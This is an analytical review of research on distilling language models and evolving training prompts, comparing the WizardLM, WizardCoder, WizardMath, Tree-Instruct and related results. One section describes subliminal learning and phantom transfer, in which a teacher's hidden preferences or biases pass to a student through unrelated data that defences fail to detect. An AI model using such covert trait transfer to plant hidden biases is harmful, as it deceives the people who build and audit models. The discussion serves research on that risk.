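The usual practical advice is still often to choose a teacher from the student's own model family. Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B learned best from its own instruction-tuned version. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) recommends matching families for multilingual data, and attributes the benefit to shared tokenization and similar architecture. In its experiments, matching helped more than raising the number of examples from 10,000 to 25,000, which added only 0.21 points. But the reasoning results don't consistently follow this rule. Llama-3.1-8B learned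 best from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1, while Nemotron-Super, which Nvidia built from a Llama model, ranked sixth of 11.

Another option is to use several teachers. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) assigns each prompt to the teacher that seems to suit the student, and often picks small teachers for small students. It used long reasoning answers sparingly, and a student trained only on such answers did worse. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) goes further and chooses among several correct answers to the same prompt.

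For Evol-Instruct, these results mean that comparing two evolvers can be misleading when each also writes the answers. A stronger model may write better prompts but answers that suit the student less, and the two effects would partly cancel out. This could explain the tiny difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the WizardCoder table, if GPT-4 also wrote the answers.

### The case that students copy only style

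A month after the first WizardLM paper, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley questioned whether training on ChatGPT's answers improved a model's abilities at all, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They assembled a broad dataset from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

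About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The students' ratings soon stopped improving with more training data but kept improving with larger base models. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern.

Automatic tests gave very different results. Training on the broad imitation data didn't improve the students' scores on MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions (a test of short factual questions), and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

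The raters and the tests were partly measuring different things. Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. On the remaining prompts, a worker without specialist knowledge could easily miss a factual mistake in a confident, well-organized answer. In one example, a student model's explanation of how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another copies ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list and a summary, but is wrong throughout.

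The students did copy ChatGPT's style very accurately. This table compares their answers with ChatGPT's and includes a second, independently sampled ChatGPT answer as a practical upper limit.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
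| Correlation of answer length with ChatGPT's | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, and that a modest amount of tuning only trains it to use what it has already learned. They recommended building better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

They also reported an exception, in which imitating one narrow skill worked much better than imitating everything at once. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, more than half the way to ChatGPT's 31.

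### Explanations, code and mathematics

One early reply was Orca, another Microsoft model from 2023, which was trained on GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers. *WizardLM* describes Orca as capturing both the reasoning process and the surface text. This is plausible, because the student is trained on every step the teacher writes out and can try the same steps on other problems.

The Wizard results for code and mathematics are harder to explain by style alone. A confident tone can't account for WizardCoder's large gain on HumanEval. The results for GPT-2-XL challenge that explanation most directly, because this 1.5-billion-parameter model is the same kind as the smallest one that Gudibande and colleagues used. *WizardMath* lists the model's original GSM8K score as 15.4 percent. Supervised training on 418,000 mathematics problems with GPT-4's solutions raised it to 51.9 percent, before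 any reinforcement learning.

That result came from one subject with a great deal of data, though, so it fits the exception that Gudibande and colleagues had found. The exception was larger than their paper's title suggests. They listed problem solving among the abilities that imitation fails to improve, but it can improve greatly when the training data is mostly about solving problems.

Their point about base models has held up well. In *WizardLM*, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 37.2 percent on GSM8K after training on 70,000 evolved pairs, and only 37.5 percent after training on all 250,000. Changing the base model raised the score to 59.5 percent with Mistral-7B and 70.6 percent with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

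The same is true of the long solutions that reasoning models write. In the study by Yang, Lai and colleagues, Qwen-3-14B averaged 77.1 percent after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 5,000 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 28.1. These are scores after training, so part of the difference was there before. But a modest set of solutions from a stronger model was evidently enough to turn a good base model into a competent mathematical reasoner, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that students copy only style.

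Gudibande and colleagues also expected the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit for the student. In all 55 teacher-student pairings that Yang, Lai and colleagues tested, the student scored below its teacher. But some of the Wizard students outscored their teachers. The WizardMath student that started from Qwen2.5-Math reached 77.8 percent on MATH after reinforcement learning, while the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 52.6 percent. The student's teacher was the June 2023 version. Qwen2.5-Math was a newer model specialized in mathematics, so the student didn't have to learn everything from GPT-4's data.

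The 2023 claim therefore holds only in a narrower form than its title suggests. Training on a modest amount of general conversation with a stronger model teaches style far better than facts, and people judging the results can mistake style for knowledge. The broader claim that imitation does little for coding or problem solving doesn't hold when the data concentrates on those skills.

### Errors and refusals

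The student trains on the teacher's mistakes in the same way as on its correct answers. *WizardMath* warns that the group's earlier models, WizardLM and WizardCoder, are susceptible to learning hallucinated information from their teachers. WizardMath's own supervised stage has the same weakness, and its process reward model helps only after that stage.

Correct answers can also teach the student to answer confidently when it doesn't know. Suppose ChatGPT knows the year in which a minor treaty came into force and the student doesn't. Training raises the probability of that year, but one example may not be enough for the student to store the fact reliably. Thousands of such examples can still teach it to name a year with confidence whenever someone asks for one. Gudibande and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that it may be better not to imitate a more knowledgeable model.

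Their finding that broad imitation lowered Natural Questions scores is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The test requires an exact short answer, so a student model trained on conversations may give the right name within a paragraph and be marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between conversational training data and the tests.

The student also learns the teacher's refusals. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic output and decline some requests, and models trained to imitate it learned to do the same without safety training of their own. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model into offensive language, the students' output became less toxic as they were trained on more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues count this among the benefits of imitation, because a developer gets some of the teacher's safety behaviour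 without paying people to write examples.

This evidence is about unprompted toxicity in models from 2023. It doesn't show whether a student model will refuse someone who deliberately seeks dangerous help. A student can learn refusals only if its training data contains some, and a dataset of mathematics problems would contain hardly any.

Evol-Instruct's "sorry" rule also removes some of ChatGPT's refusals, because it can't distinguish a brief refusal of a harmful request from a failure to handle a hard question. The student's training data would then contain fewer refusals than ChatGPT gave. None of the nine tests in *WizardLM* measures how the student responds to harmful requests, so the size of this effect is unknown.

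### Traits carried by unrelated data

Errors and refusals are at least visible in the training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's preferences from text that doesn't mention them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it with open models:

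1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" far more often than it did before tuning. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably when they tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and less consistently with the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

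The original effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A short calculation shows why that might matter. Let the student start with parameters θ₀, and let the teacher be the same model with a small change δ that gives it some preference. On an input x, their outputs differ by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

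$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever x is about. Even a step on random numbers either moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change or doesn't move it along that direction at all. If the teacher has a different base model, the two have no common starting point θ₀ and the argument doesn't apply. The calculation covers one small step on exact outputs, so it doesn't show that a preference will become noticeable after real training on sampled text.

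Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even when teacher and student shared a base model. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, and the correction's rank limits how complex it can be. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, and both faded at higher ranks. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the effect disappeared. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

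The system prompt also mattered. Qwen normally names the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers under the same prompt at the best rank. The rate was only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the prompt. These results don't explain why the effect was so consistent with OpenAI's models, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its tuning service works.

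The original WizardLM experiment does not meet the conditions for subliminal learning, because ChatGPT and LLaMA have different base models and the training appears to have updated all of LLaMA's weights. But ChatGPT's biases could still have reached LLaMA in another way. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a simple dataset of concise answers carried biases from one model family to another. None of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. The 2026 paper also reports that different teacher models express the same bias through different words, so a filter made for one teacher may miss the bias in another's answers.

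Following the advice to match the teacher to the student can restore the original condition, in which both start from the same weights. Gemma-2-2B shares a base model with its teacher when it learns from its own instruction-tuned version. The Code Llama models that WizardCoder used for its open swap also share a base model, since they are variants of one model. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma teaching a 4-billion-parameter one belongs to the same family but starts from different weights, so the calculation above gives no reason to expect the same transfer.

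## Whether difficulty itself causes the gain

The Wizard papers credit their results mainly to harder prompts. Luo and colleagues, for example, call instruction complexity "the key to achieving exceptional coding performance". But evolving a prompt changes other things too. A harder prompt usually gets a longer answer, each round adds new examples, and in-breadth evolving changes the topic. In some comparisons, the evolved prompts also have answers from a better writer than the seeds do. Any of these changes could improve the student, and each leads to a different prediction:

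| Possible cause | What should happen if it explains the gain |
|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Harder rounds train better students, and easier rewrites help little |
| More examples | The gain disappears when both datasets have the same number of examples |
| More tokens | The gain disappears when both datasets have the same total length |
| Longer answers | Long answers to easy prompts help about as much |
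| Better answers | Having the same teacher answer the seeds produces most of the gain |
| Different topics | New prompts of unchanged difficulty help, mainly on the topics they add |

Answer length is the hardest of these to separate from difficulty. A problem that takes eight steps has a longer solution than one that takes two, and the student may learn from the extra steps. Holding length constant may therefore remove part of the effect of difficulty, but if length varies, the student may score higher only because it has learned to write more.

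### Scores after each round

For *WizardLM*, Xu and colleagues trained one student on the seeds and another on the output of each round, using about 52,000 pairs each time. The average score over nine tests rose with every round, and the number of examples can't explain the rise because the datasets were the same size. The number of examples also matters little, since training on all 250,000 pairs instead of 70,000 raised the average only from 58.96 to 60.30, and the 70,000-pair student's average had changed by a full point during the last half-pass of its training.

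Nearly two-thirds of the increase in difficulty came in the first round. Five people rated the seed prompts at 3.15 out of 10 on average, and the prompts from the four rounds at 5.51, 5.86, 6.49 and 6.82.

The gains were also larger on tests where the student writes its own answers than on tests where it chooses among given ones. The Alpaca baseline was trained on the same number of examples, with answers from ChatGPT. WizardLM beat it by 5 to 9 points on the four multiple-choice tests, 15 on HumanEval, 29 on GSM8K and 42 on AlpacaEval. Longer and more detailed training answers would produce this pattern, but harder prompts could too, because multiple-choice tests depend heavily on knowledge from pretraining.

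For WizardCoder, Luo and colleagues also trained a fresh student on each round alone:

| Training data | Examples | HumanEval (%) | Problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 20,000 | 45.7 | 75 |
| Round 1 | 18,800 | 56.1 | 92 |
| Round 2 | 19,700 | 53.0 | 87 |
| Round 3 | 19,300 | 54.3 | 89 |
| Round 4 | 19,000 | 51.2 | 84 |

All four evolved rounds scored higher than the seeds, but none of the later rounds scored higher than the first. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the apparent decline may be chance. But if difficulty were causing the gain, the fourth round should have scored highest, and it scored lowest of the four. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the harder problems, and nobody ran its programs to catch them.

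Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2.3 million training tokens in each dataset. Training on the seeds then gave a score of 44.5 percent, and training on the first round gave 51.8, a gain of 12 problems instead of 17. So extra tokens account for perhaps 30 percent of the first round's advantage, though this estimate is based on a difference of only five problems. Better answers may account for some of the rest, because a different language model wrote Code Alpaca's answers and they don't describe having GPT-3.5 answer the seeds again.

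The released 15-billion-parameter WizardCoder, trained on the seed data and three rounds of evolved data together, solved 98 problems. Training on the third round alone gave a model that solved 89, even though that round is harder on average than the merged dataset. This favours variety over difficulty as an explanation for the gain.

### Easier problems that helped almost as much

*WizardMath* has a comparison that the other two papers lack, because its method also makes problems easier. Its developers trained Mistral-7B on the original problems plus different combinations of rounds. The scores are from the supervised stage, in percent:

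| Added to the original problems | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.7 | 15.1 |
| First easier round | 71.9 | 30.3 |
| Second easier round | 70.5 | 28.7 |
| First harder round | 73.7 | 33.4 |
| Second harder round | 71.6 | 32.6 |
| Third harder round | 70.2 | 30.9 |
| Both easier rounds | 74.5 | 34.7 |
| First two harder rounds | 77.1 | 38.6 |
| All three harder rounds | 78.6 | 42.5 |
| All five rounds | 81.2 | 46.2 |

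Making the training problems easier raised the GSM8K score by 12.2 points, and making them harder raised it by 14.0. If difficulty caused the improvement, the easier problems should have raised the score very little.

Both kinds of round also enlarge the dataset and change who wrote the solutions. GPT-4 rewrote each original problem six times per round, so adding one round makes the dataset about seven times as large. GPT-4 also solved all the new problems, whereas people solved the original ones. The jump from the first row to the others therefore combines the effects of more problems, a different author of the solutions and a change in difficulty.

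As with WizardCoder, no later round beat the first on its own, and here the scores on both tests fell with each harder round. Scores kept rising as rounds were combined, and adding the two easier rounds to the three harder ones raised both scores again. A student model evidently benefits from seeing more different problems, including easy ones.

The harder rounds had a real advantage over the easier ones. On GSM8K, the difference between the first easier and first harder rounds is only about 24 problems, which could be chance. But on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the model trained on the harder round solved about 155 more.

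### Adding complexity under a fixed token budget

In *Tree-Instruct*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of complexity from that of changes in topic. They objected that WizardLM's in-depth prompts let an instruction drift from its original topic, so a gain might come from diversity. Their prompt has GPT-4 parse an instruction into a semantic tree of its main concepts and how they relate. GPT-4 then adds a set number of nodes, each a meaningful noun or verb, and turns the larger tree back into a sentence. The number of added nodes controls the complexity.

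One seed is a ten-word request about strategies to reduce air pollution. Tree-Instruct adds ten nodes to it, which produces a 44-word request that mentions factories, vehicles, monitoring equipment and regulations. Three rounds of WizardLM's deepening prompt produced a wordier request that is still about reducing air pollution, but it brings in socio-economic progress and calls for methods anchored in "cutting-edge quantum and classical scientific principles". GPT-4 rated how well the rewrites kept to their originals on a scale from 0 to 1, giving Tree-Instruct 0.69 and the deepening prompt 0.56. Tree-Instruct therefore reduces drift from the original request but doesn't eliminate it.

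The number of nodes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It measures how much detail a request contains, and detail can make a request easier to answer by specifying what to include.

Zhao and colleagues started from 1,000 Alpaca instructions with answers by GPT-4, which also answered every rewrite. They then trained Llama 2 on each dataset. The win rates are from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003 as the reference model:

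| Training data | Total tokens | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original instructions | 186,000 | 46.0 |
| 4,000 original instructions | 757,000 | 55.9 |
| 1,000 with 3 added nodes | 386,000 | 59.5 |
| 1,000 after three rounds of deepening | 557,000 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 with 6 added nodes | 547,000 | 66.4 |
| 1,000 with 10 added nodes | 609,000 | 72.7 |

Training on the ten-node instructions scored 16.8 points higher than training on four times as many simple ones, and used a fifth fewer tokens. Even the three-node instructions did better than the simple ones, with about half the tokens. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't come mainly from the total number of examples or tokens.

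The comparison with 4,000 simple pairs is weak evidence against the idea that longer answers cause the gain. The original pairs average 186 tokens, and the ten-node pairs average 609. In the pollution example, the instruction grew by only 34 words, so most of the extra 400 or so tokens must be in the answers. The 4,000 simple pairs match the total number of tokens with more short answers, while the student trained on ten-node data saw much longer ones. GPT-4 then judged that student's answers without any correction for length.

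Training order also affects the result, which is another reason for caution. Zhao and colleagues trained student models on the three-, six- and ten-node datasets together. The win rate was 71.0 percent when the data went from easy to hard, 65.1 percent from hard to easy, and 62.6 percent when mixed. Order alone changed the result by about 8 points, half the advantage over the 4,000 simple instructions.

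None of these orders matched the 72.7 percent from training on the hardest dataset alone, whereas WizardCoder and WizardMath did best with merged datasets. This may be because merging added many new problems in the Wizard experiments, while the three tree datasets are versions of the same 1,000 instructions.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, even when the extra text adds little. Telling a model to go into more detail can raise its win rate without making it more capable. This is a serious problem for research on evolved prompts, because answers to these prompts are usually longer and student models imitate the length of the answers they are trained on.

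AlpacaEval's developers later introduced a length-controlled score. It uses a logistic regression to estimate how much of a model's win rate comes from length. In simplified form, if p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the reference answer,

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = q + b\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, b is the judge's preference for length, and q is the model's advantage apart from length. The full version limits the influence of extreme lengths and also allows for how hard each prompt is. The corrected win rate is the value of p when Δ is zero:

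$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q}}$$

A preference for longer answers can change a ranking. On a 2023 leaderboard that Zhao and colleagues reproduce, OpenChat-V3.1 won 89.49 percent of its comparisons and ChatGPT won 89.37 percent, but ChatGPT's answers were 44 percent shorter. In log-odds, their scores are 2.14 and 2.13. Suppose, using invented numbers, that length contributed 0.5 to OpenChat's score and 0.3 to ChatGPT's. Subtracting these leaves 1.64 and 1.83, or win rates of 83.8 and 86.2 percent, which puts ChatGPT ahead. The original scores are so close that any noticeable preference for length would reverse the order.

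On the same scale, length bias would have to double the student's odds of winning to explain the whole difference in Tree-Instruct's main result. Those odds were 1.27 to 1 after training on 4,000 simple instructions and 2.66 to 1 after training on 1,000 ten-node instructions. Length bias could have that effect if the student's answers became several times longer, but Zhao and colleagues don't report the lengths for this experiment.

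The paper does report answer lengths for a second experiment, which took 1,147 of 6,206 conversations between people and GPT-4 and added three nodes to an instruction in each. The Llama 2 student's win rate rose from 84.6 to 86.2 percent, while its answers became 3 percent shorter. The original LLaMA's win rate rose from 80.9 to 81.8 percent, with answers 5 percent shorter. A preference for long answers can't explain these gains, but they amount to only about 13 and 8 of the 805 test prompts, so they could be chance.

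### Choosing examples instead of rewriting them

If long answers were enough, researchers could select them from existing data instead of evolving prompts. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) took the 1,000 pairs with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000, and did the same with an Evol-Instruct dataset. With GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as judges, students trained on these pairs beat students trained on examples chosen by more elaborate methods. The students trained on long answers also remained competitive on tests of factual knowledge.

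This result suggests that answer length matters more, and deliberately making prompts harder matters less. But selecting the longest answers also tends to select more demanding prompts, because a simple question, such as one asking for a capital city, rarely gets a long answer.

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) selected examples by complexity, quality and diversity, and studied each in a controlled comparison. To build its complexity scorer, the paper used Evol-Instruct to make several versions of the same instruction, had ChatGPT compare and score them together, and trained a smaller model to predict the scores. The final selection favoured instruction-answer pairs that scored well on both complexity and answer quality, and skipped those too similar to pairs already chosen.

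The resulting models, called Deita, matched or beat leading open models trained on ten times as many examples. This is further evidence that the gain doesn't come from the number of examples. It also supports using complexity to select data, but the final recipe combines complexity with two other criteria, so its success doesn't show how much complexity contributed.

### The mix of topics

An experiment in *WizardLM* shows how much the subject of the prompts can matter. Xu and colleagues evolved prompts from ShareGPT instead of Alpaca. ChatGPT had rated the original ShareGPT prompts harder than Alpaca's, at 4.63 compared with 3.00. With the ShareGPT prompts, the student model's AlpacaEval score rose from 75.3 to 86.3 percent, but its GSM8K score fell from 37.2 to 31.5.

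Xu and colleagues then had ChatGPT identify the mathematics questions in 2,000 instructions from each source. These questions made up 4.3 percent of the ShareGPT sample and 11.8 percent of the Alpaca sample. ShareGPT's seeds were harder overall, but that didn't compensate for having fewer about mathematics.

Coverage can also matter within one subject. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, mapped mathematics problems using the student's internal representations, so that problems the student represents similarly are close together. Students were less accurate in areas of the map with few training examples, and the correlation between the density of training examples and accuracy was 0.81.

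The researchers then generated new problems for the sparse areas. They chose two problems from opposite sides of an area, averaged their representations, and had the student model turn the average back into text. Mistral Large used this rough text and the two originals to write a finished problem with a solution. In the control, Mistral Large wrote a new problem from one randomly chosen original.

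Students trained on the targeted problems scored higher than the control in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered three student models, two benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) and three training set sizes (500, 1,000 and 4,500 generated examples). With 500 examples, Mistral-7B scored 62.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 35.4 percent for the control. With 4,500 examples, it scored 74.6 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for the control.

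Both generation prompts included a request for a challenging problem, so the advantage didn't come from a deliberate increase in difficulty. Combining two original problems may still have produced harder problems than varying one, but nobody measured this.

### Learning without a teacher's answers

Reinforcement learning gives the student no teacher's answers to copy, which removes one rival explanation for the gain. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) used reinforcement learning to compare evolved logic tasks with the seed tasks they came from. After 240 training steps, accuracy was 14.2 percent higher, in relative terms, with the evolved tasks than with the seed tasks.

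Responses to the evolved tasks also grew longer, from about 2,150 tokens to 3,300, while responses to the seed tasks shrank from about 2,400 to 1,200. When both students had generated about 1.09 billion tokens, the student given evolved tasks had an accuracy of 24.8 percent and the student given seed tasks had 23.1 percent. The relative advantage was then 7.3 percent, about half the original figure.

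The other half may also be related to difficulty. The student wrote longer responses to the evolved tasks during training, presumably because the tasks needed more reasoning. The 7.3 percent figure is the relevant one for someone with a fixed computing budget, but the extra reasoning is still part of the effect that harder tasks have on a student.

### How much of the gain belongs to difficulty

WizardMath allows the most direct estimate, because its easier and harder rounds have the same teacher and the same number of rewrites per problem. If S is the student's score, the share of the gain that depends on making problems harder instead of easier is

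$$\frac{S_{\text{harder}} - S_{\text{easier}}}{S_{\text{harder}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

With one round, making the problems harder accounts for 1.8 of the 14.0 points gained on GSM8K (13 percent) and 3.1 of the 18.3 points gained on MATH (17 percent). With two rounds, the shares are 15 and 17 percent. About five-sixths of the gain therefore came with any new set of problems that GPT-4 wrote and answered.

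The true share could be higher, because GPT-4 presumably makes more mistakes on harder problems, which would hide some of their value. It could also be lower, because the comparison is with problems easier than the seeds rather than equally difficult ones. The estimate applies to one 7-billion-parameter student for which most of MATH was too hard, and a stronger student might gain less from easy problems.

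For WizardCoder, difficulty can account for at most the 7.3 points that the first round gained at equal token counts, and the later rounds provide no evidence of a further benefit. WizardLM's chat results don't support a similar estimate, because much of the largest gain could come from longer answers and the judge's preference for them.

Difficulty probably helps up to a point. Very simple seed prompts leave a student model little to learn, and one round of evolving fixes much of that. Where the benefit stops probably depends on the student, and some recent methods select data accordingly. ExecVerify keeps only questions that a model usually gets wrong, while KITE selects questions on which the student is moderately uncertain. Neither compares its selected questions with easier ones that have equally long answers.

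A cleaner experiment would train a student model only on prompts generated with WizardLM's in-breadth prompt, paired with ChatGPT's answers. This would show how much new prompts help when they are no harder than the seeds. Xu and colleagues could have run this experiment from the start, but they don't report doing so.

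## Evolved prompts compared with human-written prompts

A table in *WizardLM* is the main evidence that evolved prompts beat human-written ones. It compares three 13-billion-parameter models, each trained on 70,000 examples: Alpaca on unevolved prompts written by a model, Vicuna on prompts from real users, and WizardLM on mostly evolved prompts. ChatGPT wrote the answers in all three training sets, so the table compares the effects of the prompts.

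| Test | Alpaca | Vicuna | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.6 | 50.8 | 52.9 |
| ARC | 51.2 | 51.7 | 57.3 |
| HellaSwag | 76.3 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.6 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| HumanEval | 9.2 | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| GSM8K | 8.4 | 24.3 | 37.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.3 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 4.78 | 6.21 | 6.35 |
| WizardEval | 76.6 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| Average | 43.44 | 54.60 | 58.96 |

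WizardEval is Xu and colleagues' own set of 218 prompts from real users. GPT-4 scores each model's responses to them relative to ChatGPT's. The average uses the MT-Bench score multiplied by ten.

WizardLM leads Vicuna by 4.4 points. GPT-4 judged the last three tests, and such judges tend to favour longer answers, but WizardLM also has a higher average on the other six tests, at 50.5 to Vicuna's 45.3.

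About four-fifths of WizardLM's lead over Vicuna across the six tests comes from HumanEval and GSM8K. WizardLM solved about 19 more of HumanEval's 164 programming problems and about 170 more of GSM8K's 1,319 arithmetic problems. On the four multiple-choice tests, it led by only 1.6 points on average, and Vicuna scored higher on TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common falsehoods.

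In the same table, Vicuna, which was trained on human prompts, scores 11.2 points higher than Alpaca, which was trained on prompts that a model wrote without evolving them. That gap is more than twice WizardLM's lead over Vicuna. If the comparison is fair, the unevolved prompts were much worse than what people typed into ChatGPT, and evolution more than made up the difference.

The subjects in the training data may explain much of the large gains in code and arithmetic. Tülu, a model from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), also started from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its training data combined human-written and model-written sets, including worked solutions to reasoning problems and the Code Alpaca programming instructions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Tülu scored 21.3 percent on HumanEval and 36.5 percent on GSM8K, close to WizardLM on both. Although Tülu had about 490,000 training examples,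 seven times as many as WizardLM, its scores suggest that a student can reach this level without evolved prompts if its data covers programming and mathematics.

### Evolving the human prompts

Comparing Vicuna with the student that Xu and colleagues trained on evolved ShareGPT prompts gives a better idea of what evolving adds, because Vicuna's training prompts also came from ShareGPT.

| | Vicuna | WizardLM, Alpaca seeds | WizardLM, ShareGPT seeds |
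|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K | 24.3 | 37.2 | 31.5 |
| Average of the six tests without a judge | 45.3 | 50.5 | 50.6 |
| Average of the three tests judged by GPT-4 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 84.4 |
| Average of all nine | 54.60 | 58.96 | 61.87 |

The student trained on evolved ShareGPT prompts beat Vicuna by 7.3 points overall and scored twice as high on HumanEval. It also overtook Vicuna on TruthfulQA, with 54.6. These results are the paper's best evidence that evolving improves on human prompts, but the two models also learned from different answers. ChatGPT wrote new answers for the evolved prompts, while Vicuna learned from the answers that users had chosen to share.

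On GSM8K, WizardLM's lead over Vicuna is 12.8 points with Alpaca's seed prompts and 7.1 with ShareGPT's. The 5.7-point difference is probably because Alpaca's seeds contain a larger share of mathematics.

Xu and colleagues conclude that ShareGPT is the better source of seed prompts. About 97 percent of its advantage comes from the three tests that GPT-4 judged, and the two sources tie on the other six. Human seeds may help mainly because these three tests consist largely of the kinds of request that people send to chatbots. WizardEval took some of its prompts from ShareGPT, so a few could have appeared in the training data. The result still supports having people supply the prompts and a model make them harder.

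### What the human judges preferred

The first version of *WizardLM*, from April 2023, used a 7-billion-parameter student model and relied more on human judgement. Ten annotators each saw answers to the same prompt from Alpaca, Vicuna, WizardLM and ChatGPT, in random order and without the models' names. They ranked the answers for relevance, knowledge, reasoning, calculation and accuracy, with ties allowed. The 218 test prompts covered 29 skills, and their difficulty was spread more evenly than in earlier test sets.

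In head-to-head comparisons, WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on these prompts, but only 3.8 points higher on the 80 questions that Vicuna's developers wrote.

WizardLM won 28.0 percent of its comparisons with ChatGPT, lost 40.8 percent, and tied the rest. But on the hardest prompts, which ChatGPT had rated at least 8 out of 10 for difficulty, WizardLM won 42.9 percent and lost 35.0 percent.

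Unlike the annotators, GPT-4 favored ChatGPT on the same hard prompts, giving WizardLM about 88 percent of ChatGPT's score. Across all 29 skills, WizardLM averaged 78 percent of ChatGPT's score, with its largest shortfalls in code, mathematics and reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that the annotators differed from GPT-4 because they liked tidy, vivid formatting and gave extra credit to code and mathematics answers that ran and passed.

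The formatting explanation is plausible, since later work found that human raters easily mistake good style for good content. The other explanation gets little support from the paper's example, a request for a simple version-control system in C++ with a difficulty of 10. WizardLM's program defines the function existBranch twice in the same class, which C++ doesn't allow, so the program won't compile. The second definition would also call itself forever. ChatGPT's program doesn't have these faults. One example can't explain 218 rankings, but it shows that a model can answer a hard prompt with something long and professional-looking that doesn't work.

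The two versions of the paper make different claims based on this evidence. The 2023 abstract says that evolved instructions "are superior to human-created ones" and that people prefer WizardLM's outputs to ChatGPT's on the most complex prompts. The abstract of the 2024 ICLR version drops both claims and says instead that WizardLM outperforms baselines such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which is a claim about particular models. The later version repeated the human evaluation with 13-billion-parameter student models and again found WizardLM ahead of both, with good agreement among the annotators. In its main table, ChatGPT scores 17 points higher than WizardLM.

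### Data with human answers

Xu and colleagues also trained a student on data written almost entirely by people: 70,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of existing language tasks with human-written instructions. The student scored 54.9 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, beating WizardLM and every other 13-billion-parameter student in the paper. But its average over the nine tests was 37.7, lower than Alpaca's, and it won only 13.7 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The answers in the collection average 39 tokens, so they prepare a student well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for conversation.

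Longer human answers gave a very different result. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. They wrote both the prompts and answers for the other 200. They also tuned the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers preferred LIMA's answers to this second model's more often than the reverse. In 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, they rated LIMA's answer at least as good.

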